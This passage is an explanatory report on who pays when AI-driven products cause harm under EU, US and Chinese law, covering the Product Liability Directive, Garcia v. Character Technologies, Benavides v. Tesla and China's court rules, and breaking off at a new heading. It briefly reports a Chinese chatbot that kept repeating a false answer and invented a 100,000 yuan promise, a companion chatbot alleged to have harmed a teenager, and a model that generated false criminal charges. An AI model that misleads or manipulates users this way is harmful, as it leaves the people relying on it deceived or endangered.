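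The case for holding a company liable looks stronger if it is large and sells access to the same models it gives away. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes Germany's exemption in the same either-or terms, so the German law probably does not settle the question, and the EU's Court of Justice may have to.

The German company must pay the worker under either reading. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, while the software's author is not. The exemption matters if the German company tries to recover the money from the developer or goes bankrupt before paying. If the company is bankrupt and the developer is exempt, the worker may receive only what the statutory insurance covers, which does not include pain and suffering.

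### Recovering money from a Chinese developer

The Directive allows a company that has paid the victim to pursue the other liable companies under national law. German law divides the compensation according to how much each party contributed to the damage. If the developer is exempt, the German company has no such claim against the developer and would need another legal basis, such as a contract.

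A developer that is not exempt can still rely on its licence. Apache 2.0, for example, disclaims warranties and excludes most liability to the licensee. A German court might strike down some of these terms, because German law restricts unfair standard terms even between businesses. But the company would have to win that argument and also prove that the fault was in the original weights.

A company that won a German judgment would then have to collect the money from the Chinese developer. Germany and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. Chinese courts can enforce a foreign judgment if they are satisfied that the other country would do the same for theirs, but the process is slow and uncertain. If the chance of collecting €80,000 were one in four, the claim would be worth €20,000 before the cost of lawyers and translators. Many companies would reasonably give up,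 even if seven robot makers were paying for the same flaw. Collecting is easier if the developer has assets in the EU, since a German court can have those seized. Alibaba's cloud business runs data centres in Frankfurt, though the company that owns them may not be the one that published the model.

An integrator has a much better chance of recovering its losses if it negotiates before an accident. It could buy a support contract in which the developer agrees to pay for injuries caused by faults in the model and to arbitrate disputes. China and Germany have both joined the New York Convention, under which courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. The integrator could also get the model from a European host that accepts liability. Either option costs money, which makes a free model less appealing.

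### Which countries have passed their laws

EU directives generally bind companies only through national law. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, scheduled a vote on its product liability bill for 8 October 2026 (Hausding 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the bill that week. The law applies from 9 December. Nicolas calls it the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989.

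Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted laws by August 2026, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, since updated by the law firm Covington). Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden had published bills, and some may have passed them since. In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, Januschewsky reports. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain in mid-2026.

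If a country is late in implementing the Directive, an injured worker there has to sue under the existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can. The worker may also have a claim against the state for the delay. Robots already count as products under the existing law, so the worker would mainly lose the Directive's help with disclosure and proof, which could easily decide a case about a neural network.

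The Directive allows few national differences, but some remain. Freeman and colleagues report that Finland's draft has no development risk defence, while Germany and eight other countries keep it. Denmark's draft would allow courts to order companies to create new documents from existing information, whereas Finland's would not. Denmark also plans to make distributors liable unless they show they were not at fault. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) raises the possibility of forum shopping, in which claimants choose the country with the most favourable rules.

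### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the product liability reform. It would have covered claims based on fault, for example against a factory that used an AI system carelessly. Courts could have ordered providers and deployers of high-risk AI to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, would have presumed that a defendant's proven fault caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

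The injured worker loses little, since the German company is liable without fault. The proposal would have helped more with losses that the product Directive doesn't cover. If the robot misread a pressure gauge and the factory had to stop production for a week, but nobody was injured, the factory could not use the Directive. It would have to rely on its contract with the German company or on ordinary negligence law, without special rules on evidence.

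### Insurance, small firms and opaque models

Businesses object that the new rules will make insurance more expensive and lawsuits more common. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice for insurance brokers, warns of gaps in existing policies. *Product liability extended*, from the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK), predicts that more people will sue.

Insurance may well cost more, but part of that cost covers injuries that victims or public insurers would otherwise pay for. In the earlier example of 500 robots and four injuries a year, damages of €200,000 per injury would come to €1,600 per robot. A €300 scanner that prevents three of the four injuries would cut the total to €700 per robot, including the scanner. An insurer that charges according to risk would therefore give the company a strong reason to fit one. This works only if insurers can judge the risk, which is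 hard when nobody knows how often a new model fails. The Commission must examine the availability of product liability insurance in its first evaluation, due by December 2030.

Trade secrets are another concern. In its statement on the German bill, DIHK argued that companies' know-how may not be safe without a procedure for a judge to examine sensitive documents in private. The Directive already allows courts to restrict access to documents and hearings, but companies may not find that enough if the other side or its lawyers can still read the documents.

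The Directive allows an integrator to agree not to reclaim money from a small software supplier. Germany's and Slovakia's drafts left this rule out, and Germany's government considered it unnecessary because contract law already allows such agreements. The rule doesn't help small integrators. A robot maker with twenty employees owes the same €200,000 as a large one and is less likely to recover anything from a supplier in China. Exempting the small company would leave the injured worker without compensation. Insurance is the better answer, but the Directive does not require manufacturers to have it.

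The German company chose the model and could test it, while the worker had no say. This weakens the argument that the presumptions are unfair to manufacturers because they understand the model no better than the worker does. The company can also rebut a presumption without explaining the model's weights, for example with logs showing that the robot detected the worker and stopped before a forklift pushed it into the worker. Companies that keep detailed logs will therefore be better protected, although the logs may also prove the worker's case.

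The Directive allows but does not require member states to run schemes that compensate victims when the liable companies are insolvent, preferably without using public money.

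## American courts and the model supplier as maker of a component

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's product liability directive. An injured person sues under state law. Judges have largely developed that law case by case, and few of the cases involve AI models. The best-known ruling on whether a model's supplier can be liable for another company's product concerns a chatbot.

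### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, in April 2023. He grew attached to a character from *Game of Thrones*, became withdrawn and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with the company's two founders and Google.

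Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia sued Google because the founders had worked there on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google had declined to release, citing its safety policies. They left in 2021 to start their own company. Garcia alleged that the model behind the app "was invented and initially built at Google". Google's cloud business later supplied processors to run the model. In 2024, Google licensed the startup's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

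On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let the product liability claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. At that stage a judge has to treat the complaint's factual allegations as true, so the order decided only whether Garcia would have a claim if she proved them.

The defendants argued that the app was a service. Florida's strict liability covers products, and courts generally don't count words or ideas as products. Conway held that the app was a product where the claims arose from its design, such as its failure to check users' ages or the human mannerisms of its characters. Her holding did not cover claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

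On this reasoning, a family whose child was burned after following Kumma's match instructions should sue over the bear's missing filter, because a claim about the words themselves would probably fail. The example robot raises fewer problems of this kind, because its model's output moves a 40 kg machine and American courts have long treated machines as products. It is still an open question whether a file of weights is itself a product.

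### When the maker of a part is liable

Conway took the rule on component makers from a 2002 Florida appeal ruling, which followed the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that many courts use. A supplier can be liable in two ways:

- The part itself was defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

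The first rule covers a motor that catches fire. The second covers a motor that has no defect of its own but is too powerful for its machine, if the motor's supplier helped design the machine around it.

Conway found that Garcia's complaint, if true, satisfied the rule. It alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the product would not have existed without Google's processors. Conway wrote that if Garcia had meant only that the startup used technology similar to what Google had made public, Google would not have supplied a component. She cited a case in which the makers of a drug had not "supplied" its label to a generic drug maker merely because the generic drug maker copied it.

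The theory is weakest for the processors, because renting out computing power is the ordinary business of a cloud company and is hard to describe as integrating a model into an app. Conway contrasted the case with an earlier one about car seats, in which a supplier that had designed seats together with the carmaker Saturn had not done enough to be liable for their integration. She partly answered this objection when she ruled on a separate claim that Google had aided the startup's wrongdoing. There she pointed out that the complaint described services Google had tailored to this customer and did not offer to the general public. Google rejected the whole theory and told Law360, for *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it.

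In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia before any jury had tested her allegations. They also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the lawsuit, JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Other injured people can still argue the component theory, but a trial judge's order doesn't bind other courts and no appeal ruling supports it.

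### An adviser and a lab that only published weights

Suppose the American developer in the API variant sends engineers to help the German company. They write the instructions that accompany each camera image, and they recommend dropping the camera that faces the floor because it slows the model's replies. The robot then fails to see a crouching worker. Even if the model itself is not defective, the developer could be liable under the second rule because it helped create a dangerous combination. A developer that only sold access and published a manual would resemble the seat supplier and would probably not be liable under that rule.

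The developer could still be liable under the first rule if the model itself was defective, but this is harder to show for a general-purpose part. American courts do not usually expect the supplier of such a part to foresee every hazard in other companies' products. A model that describes photographs well is not defective just because somebody uses it to steer a robot. The case for liability is much stronger if the developer advertised the model for robots, as Google does with Gemini Robotics ER.

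The second rule exposes a developer to lawsuits if its engineers advise a robot maker, so a cautious legal department might tell them not to, even though their advice may be the cheapest way to prevent an accident. The developer can charge for that risk in a contract, but small robot makers may then go without the advice.

A lab that only published weights took no part in designing the robot, so the second rule hardly applies. Conway's remark about public technology also seems to give it some protection, but she was discussing technology similar to Google's. The German company copies the Chinese developer's actual file into every robot, which is much closer to fitting a supplied part. The lab's better defence may be that it sold nothing. American strict liability applies to companies in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products, and whether a free upload counts is about as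 unclear as it is under the EU directive. Even if it does, the worker must prove that the weights were already defective when the lab published them, before the German company's fine-tuning.

### Benavides v. Tesla

These arguments about who supplied what did not arise in the main American trial over driving software, because Tesla made both the car and the software. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

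Their lawyers argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, CBT News reported. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

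Tesla's $42.6 million was a 33% share of about $129 million in total compensation. Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own share of the fault, so the plaintiffs could not collect the other 67% from Tesla. McGee had already settled with them. In the EU, by contrast, an injured person can demand the whole sum from any one of the liable companies. If a Florida jury put 40% of the fault on a Chinese model developer that never came to court, the German company that built in the model would argue that it owed only 60%. The worker would reply that a manufacturer is liable for defective parts it builds in. If the worker lost that argument, nobody would pay the 40%.

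Tesla asked for a new trial or a smaller award, arguing among other things that McGee alone had caused the crash and that total compensation should not exceed $69 million (Tesla, 2025). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. Those states' attorneys general filed a brief in July 2026 asking it to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The limit would cut the total from $243 million to about $170 million. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, wants no punitive damages, or at most a sum equal to the compensation,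 which would bring the total to about $85 million. It argues that the plaintiffs tried the case purely on strict liability, which doesn't require fault, while punitive damages require outrageous conduct, and that Tesla had followed industry standards and warned its drivers. It has a point about the tension between the two doctrines, but Florida courts sometimes allow punitive damages in strict liability cases, and Bloom had already heard the evidence about Tesla's conduct.

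Whatever happens to the punitive award, the plaintiffs could sue one company that was able to change the software, held the crash data, could not avoid an American court, and could afford the damages.

### Reaching a developer in China

A court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over the particular defendant. Conway explained in the order that a Florida court first asks whether the state's own statute covers an outside defendant, and then whether constitutional due process allows the case. Even the founders of Character Technologies, who had worked in the American tech industry for years, disputed Florida's authority over them. Garcia conceded that neither of the usual tests was met and argued instead that the company was the founders' alter ego. Conway did not decide the question and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on it.

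*Asahi Metal v. Superior Court* (1987) is a strong precedent for foreign makers of parts. A Taiwanese company that had made a motorcycle tyre tube sought reimbursement from a Japanese valve maker after an accident in California. The injured rider had already settled, and the Supreme Court held that it would be unreasonable for California to decide the remaining dispute between two Asian companies. A German robot maker that sued a Chinese developer in an American court to recover its losses would be in nearly the same position as the Taiwanese company.

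An injured person has a better claim to an American court but may still be unable to sue there. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a worker in New Jersey had lost four fingers in a British metal-cutting machine. The manufacturer sold through an independent distributor in Ohio, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not sue it in New Jersey because it had not aimed its sales at that state. A Chinese lab that uploads a model file for anyone to download has arguably not aimed at any state either. If the lab also sells cloud access to the same model in the injured person's state, that person can cite *Ford v. Montana* (2021), which allows a suit in a state where the company systematically serves the market for the product that caused the injury.

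The worker must then deliver the court papers. China belongs to the Hague Service Convention but objects to delivery by post, so the worker has to send the papers, with a translation, through its Ministry of Justice, which can take many months. If the developer has an American subsidiary, serving that may be quicker. Chinese law also bars companies from giving foreign courts data stored in China without official approval, so the worker may never see the training records.

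A worker who wins a judgment against a Chinese developer will have to collect it in China if the developer has no assets in the United States. The United States, like Germany, has no treaty with China on enforcing court judgments. Chinese courts have enforced several American judgments since 2017, but they can refuse to enforce the part that exceeds the actual loss. Most of an award like the one in *Benavides* is punitive, so the worker probably couldn't collect most of it there.

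For these reasons, liability often falls on whoever sold the product in America. Many states let an injured person sue every commercial seller in the supply chain. Others protect sellers that did nothing wrong, but often make an exception when the injured person can't recover from the manufacturer. Texas, for example, does so if the manufacturer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction.

Suppose the example robot injures a worker in a Texas factory. If the factory carries workers' compensation insurance, the worker generally cannot sue it. If the German company sells only through an independent importer and has never targeted Texas, it may avoid the suit, as the British manufacturer did in *Nicastro*. That leaves the importer, which cannot see or change anything inside the model. The importer can protect itself by demanding insurance and a promise of reimbursement from the German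 company before the first delivery. The worker has no such protection if the importer goes bankrupt, as the Ohio distributor in *Nicastro* did.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill that would address several of these problems. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would create a federal right to sue over harm caused by AI systems, including those built into hardware. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product, and strictly liable if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous. Under the bill, design includes the choice of training data. To prove a design defect, the injured person would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

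The bill defines "deployer" much more broadly than the EU does. It covers anyone who uses or operates an AI system for themselves or for somebody else's use, which seems to include the German company as well as the factory. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it caused the harm by deliberately misusing the system, or if it substantially modified the system. A substantial modification must change the system's purpose, function or design in a way that the original developer did not authorise and could not reasonably have anticipated.

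Fine-tuning an open-weight model may not meet that definition, since developers publish weights partly so that others can adapt them. The German company might still count as a developer because it designed the robot's complete AI system. If it didn't, the bill could make a deployer liable to the same extent as a developer that is outside the court's jurisdiction, insolvent or otherwise impossible to hold to account. The deployer could ask the developer for reimbursement, but that right is worth little if the developer can't be sued or can't pay.

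Under this rule, the German company could have itself dismissed from a lawsuit if it used the American API and the developer was in court and able to pay, provided that the company had not modified or misused the system and was not a developer itself. If it used the downloaded Chinese model, it would be liable in the developer's place. The free model would therefore carry a liability cost, which an insurer could price. But the fallback is drafted too broadly. Read literally, it would let an injured visitor claim from a factory that had bought the robot in good faith, and it would also apply to the parents who own a talking bear.

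The bill would void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability. A clause capping an API customer's recovery at a year's fees would clearly be open to challenge.

The bill would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States, a permanent resident who accepts court papers for them, before making an AI system available there. The attorney general would publish a list of the agents and could ask a court to stop a developer that had not appointed one. This would avoid the delay of serving papers in China. A federal claim would also help with jurisdiction, because federal court rules would then let a judge consider a foreign company's dealings with the whole country if no state's courts had jurisdiction over it. Neither change would make a Chinese developer pay. The bill also does not specify whether uploading weights to a public repository makes them "available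 in the United States", and it would not forbid an integrator to use a model whose developer had not appointed an agent.

The bill has not moved since the Senate sent it to committee on the day it was introduced, according to BillTrack50's *US S2937*. A broader AI bill from Senator Blackburn's office includes a title with almost the same headings. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

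### Other proposals and state laws in 2026

Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that Senate negotiators were discussing a duty for AI companies to design safe products in September 2026. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The wording of that override could matter more to an injured worker than the new duty, because the rules on component makers and sellers are state law. The AI LEAD Act would leave stronger state protections in place.

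Two narrower proposals followed in October. The CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would ease lawsuits by third parties against the companies that develop AI (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Trahan's bill would be more useful to someone hurt by a robot, because bystanders have no contract with anyone in the supply chain.

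Some states have gone further than Congress. Besides its new rules for chatbot operators, California has a law, AB 316, that took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The German company could not argue to a California jury that the robot had decided by itself where to walk. It could still argue that the robot wasn't defective or that somebody else was to blame, including a developer in China that the court cannot reach.

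## China's court rules and model registration for robots

China has no general AI law. Its courts decide who pays when AI causes harm, guided since 7 September 2026 by an opinion from the Supreme People's Court. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, controls which generative AI services companies may offer to the public. Both sets of rules affect Chinese model developers and foreign companies that sell products in China containing Chinese models.

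### A chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

In 2025 a user asked a Chinese chatbot about university admissions and got wrong information about a campus. He corrected it, but the chatbot kept repeating the error. It then promised him 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) if its answer proved wrong, and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the ruling to January 2026, but CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) cites a notice in which the court announced it on 29 December 2025.

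The promise did not bind the company, because an AI system cannot make legal commitments and the company had not set up the chatbot to make this one. The court applied ordinary fault liability rather than strict product liability. It considered chatbot output a service, not a product, because the output has no standardised, stable quality that anyone could inspect. It also thought strict liability would burden providers too heavily and hold back innovation.

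The court found that the company had taken reasonable care because it had prominently warned users that answers might be wrong, used the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy, and completed the state's security filing for its model. The court added that services in health care, psychological counselling or emotional companionship must meet higher standards. A talking bear like Kumma might well count as emotional companionship.

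Chinese providers sometimes lose such cases. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article in the courts' newspaper, 人民法院报, mentions another ruling that held a provider liable after its model generated false criminal charges.

### Fault for words, strict liability for machines

The Supreme People's Court took the same approach to generative software in its 24-article opinion, a policy document that guides judges in applying existing law. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion creates no new law but has considerable practical authority.

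Under Article 3, a person harmed by AI must prove fault unless another law provides for strict liability or presumes fault. Judges weigh how autonomous and transparent the system is, what precautions were technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm. A provider that fails to act promptly after a valid notice is liable for generated content that damages someone's reputation or privacy. A user who deliberately provokes such content is liable too.

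Physical AI products face stricter rules than generative AI because China's Civil Code makes producers strictly liable for defects. The law professor Sun Haoliang explains in *规则转译* (2026), a commentary in China's *Legal Daily* (法治日报), that AI products with a physical form, such as self-driving cars, come under product liability because they can directly injure people and damage property. Generative AI mainly produces information, so its providers are generally liable only if they are at fault. Providers of medical or financial software owe a higher standard of care, but their liability still depends on fault.

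A robot fits the description of a physical AI product. A court decides whether it is defective by considering its nature and purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user has. The injured person can claim from the producer or the seller, and the producer has a development risk defence like the EU's.

| Source of harm | What the injured person must show | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
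| A chatbot's words | Fault, harm and a causal link | The provider if at fault; a user who provoked the output |
| A defective robot | Defect, harm and a causal link | The producer or the seller |
| A defective driver-assisted car with a careless driver | The defect, the driver's fault and the harm | Each pays a share |
| A defective self-driving car | Defect, harm and a causal link | The producer or the seller, besides any ordinary traffic liability |

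This division leaves a gap for products that use a model over the internet. If the API variant of the example robot injured someone in China, the German company would be strictly liable for the robot. Its American supplier could argue that it had provided a service and was liable only for fault, following the Hangzhou ruling. The supplier could not use that argument in the EU, where the new directive treats online software as a product.

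The Hangzhou court's reasoning is also hard to apply to robots, because a model's output is no more stable and no easier to inspect when it steers a machine. The better reason for treating robots differently from other uses of a model is that they can physically injure people.

### A defective car and a careless driver

Most cars with AI on Chinese roads have driver assistance, which requires the driver to keep watching. In February 2026, the Supreme People's Court published a guiding case about a drunk man who used an illegal device to defeat the system's monitoring and slept in the passenger seat while the car drove for 20 minutes. He received a month and a half in detention and a fine of 4,000 yuan. The court confirmed that the driver remains responsible. AFP's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology* (2026) described the ruling as a nationwide benchmark.

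The September opinion adds that the driver's responsibility does not excuse the carmaker. When a defect and the driver's carelessness together cause an accident, the injured person can sue the driver and the producer or seller in one case. Under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, each pays in proportion to its share of responsibility, or an equal part if the court cannot determine the shares (安 2026, *读懂最高法新规*).

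Suppose a driver-assisted car injures a pedestrian, causing one million yuan in losses. If the court assigns 60% of the responsibility to the driver and 40% to a faulty camera system, the carmaker owes 400,000 yuan. If the court cannot work out the shares, the carmaker owes 500,000. According to the official commentary on the opinion, suing both the driver and the carmaker helps victims when the driver has little money and insurance does not cover the loss. But the carmaker owes only its share, so under the 60/40 split, a pedestrian who got nothing from the driver or their insurer would still be 600,000 yuan short. An EU claimant could demand the full million from the manufacturer.

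The opinion cites Article 1172 "and other provisions", which may include Article 1171. That article makes each party liable for the whole loss if each one's conduct alone would have caused all of it. Carmakers will therefore have a reason to argue that the defect alone would not have caused the crash.

The opinion does not apply the sharing rule to fully self-driving cars. Courts first apply the ordinary traffic-accident rules, then the rules on defects if the car was at fault. Zhang Li, a law dean in Beijing, said that such a car has no driver to share the loss, though its occupants might still have some duty to supervise it. He added that hardly any of these cars are on the road outside tests and demonstrations.

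A draft revision of the traffic law, which reached the national legislature on 25 August 2026, would go further on traffic offences. *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台* (刘, 2026) reports that the authorities would deal with the manufacturer or the importer if an offence occurs while a car's self-driving function is active. This would let them pursue the importer when the manufacturer is abroad. The provision would not by itself decide who compensates an injured person.

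Buyers can also sue manufacturers and sellers that exaggerate a car's automation. Exaggeration affects how courts divide the loss, because a driver who believed an advertisement for "self-driving" may look less careless than one who ignored a clear warning.

### Layered liability for robots

Robots usually have no driver, but several companies may have shaped what they do. In June 2026 Wang Jiangqiao, a member of the adjudication committee of the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, outlined how courts would assign blame when AI-powered robots cause harm. *Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms* (Li, 2026) describes his approach as "layered liability".

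The phrase suggests that the model developer, the robot maker and the operator would each be liable for what they control. Li Jian, who heads the Supreme People's Court division that hears intellectual property cases, has made a similar argument about copyright, saying that liability should match a party's ability to control the risk (程, 2026, *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*).

Such layers would matter mainly when companies divide the compensation among themselves, because an injured worker can claim it from the robot's producer or seller without proving which layer failed. Wang spoke three months before the Supreme People's Court issued its opinion, and one judge's account does not bind other courts.

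The new evidence rules would help in either dispute. After a road accident, courts can require manufacturers, sellers and operators to hand over true and complete records from the driving system. More generally, if a company refuses without good reason to produce relevant data it holds, the court can accept the other side's account of what the data would have shown. A robot maker that keeps no logs has no such data to produce, so this second rule works best where another law requires it to keep them.

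### A conditional exemption for open-source developers

Under the opinion, judges should consider differences between open and closed models, including how far a developer can still control the risk. The opinion also contains an exemption for open-source software, which *最高院出台新规* (2026), an article by the lawyer You Yunting on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), quotes in full. If a developer releases some of the code modules needed to develop AI software as free, open-source code, and publicly explains what they do and their security risks, a court may find it not liable when somebody else's use of them leads to an infringement.

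Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explains the reasoning in an interview with the state broadcaster (央视新闻, *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！*, 2026), saying that open-source developers charge nothing, help others to innovate and cannot control what happens to their software afterwards.

This could decide whether the German company recovers any money from the Chinese developer of its model. If it sued in China, it would avoid the difficulty of collecting a German judgment there, and the court could order the developer to produce training records that a German court could not obtain. But if the court applied Chinese law, the developer would probably rely on the open-source exemption.

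The exemption is far from certain to apply. The clause mentions code modules, so a judge would have to read "code" broadly to include model weights. The Chinese word for infringement, *qinquan*, can mean a breach of copyright or any civil wrong, including an injury, and the clause's place in the opinion's section on intellectual property supports the narrower meaning. Even without the exemption, a judge could reduce the developer's liability after considering its licence, safety measures and disclosures. *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (方, 2026), a commentary by a law professor, lists the limits of the exemption for open and closed models among the points that remain hard to apply.

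Many developers may not meet the disclosure condition. The licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B disclaim warranty and liability but do not describe the models' functions or risks. Developers probably kept the licences short so that customers' lawyers would not object, and they will probably add more detail soon. They could also publish the information elsewhere, such as in a model card, because the clause doesn't say where it must appear.

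Under this condition, publishing a known weakness would help protect the developer in court and would give integrators, such as the German company, a warning they need before building a robot. The EU AI Act's open-source exemption offers a weaker incentive to publish.

### What the regulator checks before a model goes public

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, sound, video or other content for the public in China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator. Under the Measures, a company that offers a model through an API is also a provider.

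In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee published technical requirements describing the assessment. They list 31 kinds of risk, including content that undermines "core socialist values", discrimination, and breaches of privacy or copyright. The provider must check its training data and build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of at least 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. These requirements became the basis for a national standard that took effect in November 2025.

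Most of this concerns text and images. The 2024 document also asks for safeguards that suit the risk when services are used in sensitive fields such as automatic control or medicine, but it includes no test of whether a machine stops for a crouching person.

A developer that offers its own model to the public needs a full filing. A company whose app or product directly calls an already filed model can use a simpler registration with the local cyberspace office. By the end of 2024 the regulator had recorded 302 full filings, and 105 apps or functions had completed the simpler registration that year. An integrator that fine-tunes the model first may need a full filing, because it is no longer calling the model as filed. The EU's one-third threshold for modified models is more lenient.

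The Measures exclude companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public. If the German company sold the example robot to a Chinese factory, the robot would probably not need to be registered, although it is far more likely than a chatbot to injure somebody. The developer also does not need a filing merely because a German company downloads its weights, since the Measures cover services in China. Separate export controls govern what leaves the country.

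### Two robot models cleared in Beijing

On 26 June 2026, the state-backed Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center announced that two of its models had passed the review. According to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Humanoid Robot Center Secures Regulatory First with Dual Foundational AI Approvals* (2026), these were the first models approved in China specifically for machines that act by themselves.

One model, TianHu, also called Pelican-VL, interprets camera images and plans tasks. The other, WoWu, is a world model, which predicts the physical results of a robot's movements, such as whether it will hit something. The review covered more than 100,000 simulated test cases set in homes, factories and care homes for older people. Reviewers checked where the training data came from, whether the content was acceptable and how the models behaved in unusual situations.

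The review goes well beyond the usual questions for a chatbot, but ChinaTechNews reports no failure rates, and simulated collisions are only as realistic as the simulator. The models also have to work with whatever cameras, motors and emergency stops a robot maker chooses, and a review of the models alone cannot test those combinations.

The centre plans to sell access to the models through an API, with development kits for robot makers and researchers. It holds the filing for the models, but a company that puts them into a household robot would probably have to register its own service locally. A company that uses them only in factories may not have to register anything.

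The Hangzhou court counted a completed filing as evidence of care, which helps a provider when the injured person must prove fault. But being careful is no defense for a robot maker that is strictly liable for a defect. ChinaTechNews therefore seems too optimistic when it suggests that the approval will let companies deploy robots without the liability delays it sees in Europe and North America.

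### Foreign brands with Chinese models

OpenAI and Google do not offer their models to the public in China, so foreign manufacturers often use a Chinese supplier's model there. The developer is then local and the integrator foreign, the reverse of the example robot's situation.

Samsung's Galaxy S24 phones, launched in January 2024, use Google's Gemini models in most countries. The Chinese version uses Baidu's Ernie for functions such as translating and summarising text. Baidu was cleared in August 2023 to offer Ernie to the public, so it holds the filing for the model. Samsung, which offers the functions to its customers, would need only the simpler registration if it calls Baidu's model directly.

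Tesla also uses different models in its cars in China and the United States. Its Chinese terms of use, updated in August 2025, name ByteDance's Doubao for spoken commands, such as setting the navigation or the temperature, and DeepSeek's model for conversation. Both run through ByteDance's cloud service. In the United States, Tesla's cars use Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company. In China, ByteDance and DeepSeek are responsible for filing their models, and Tesla is responsible for registering the assistant it offers to drivers.

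If the assistant gives a driver false information about a third person, that person would have to prove fault, and could notify the company running the service to stop providing the information. If a misheard command makes the car do something dangerous, Tesla, as the producer, is strictly liable for a defect in the car. It could try to recover any damages it pays from ByteDance under their contract. ByteDance can change the model on its servers, and Tesla decides which parts of the car a spoken command may control.

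A Chinese court can reach both the integrator and the model developer, because both have assets in China. Tesla has a factory in Shanghai, Samsung has subsidiaries in China, and Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek are based there. A person injured in China is therefore better placed to collect damages than a worker in Germany or Texas whose robot runs a downloaded Chinese model.

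## The American ban on Chinese and Russian software in cars

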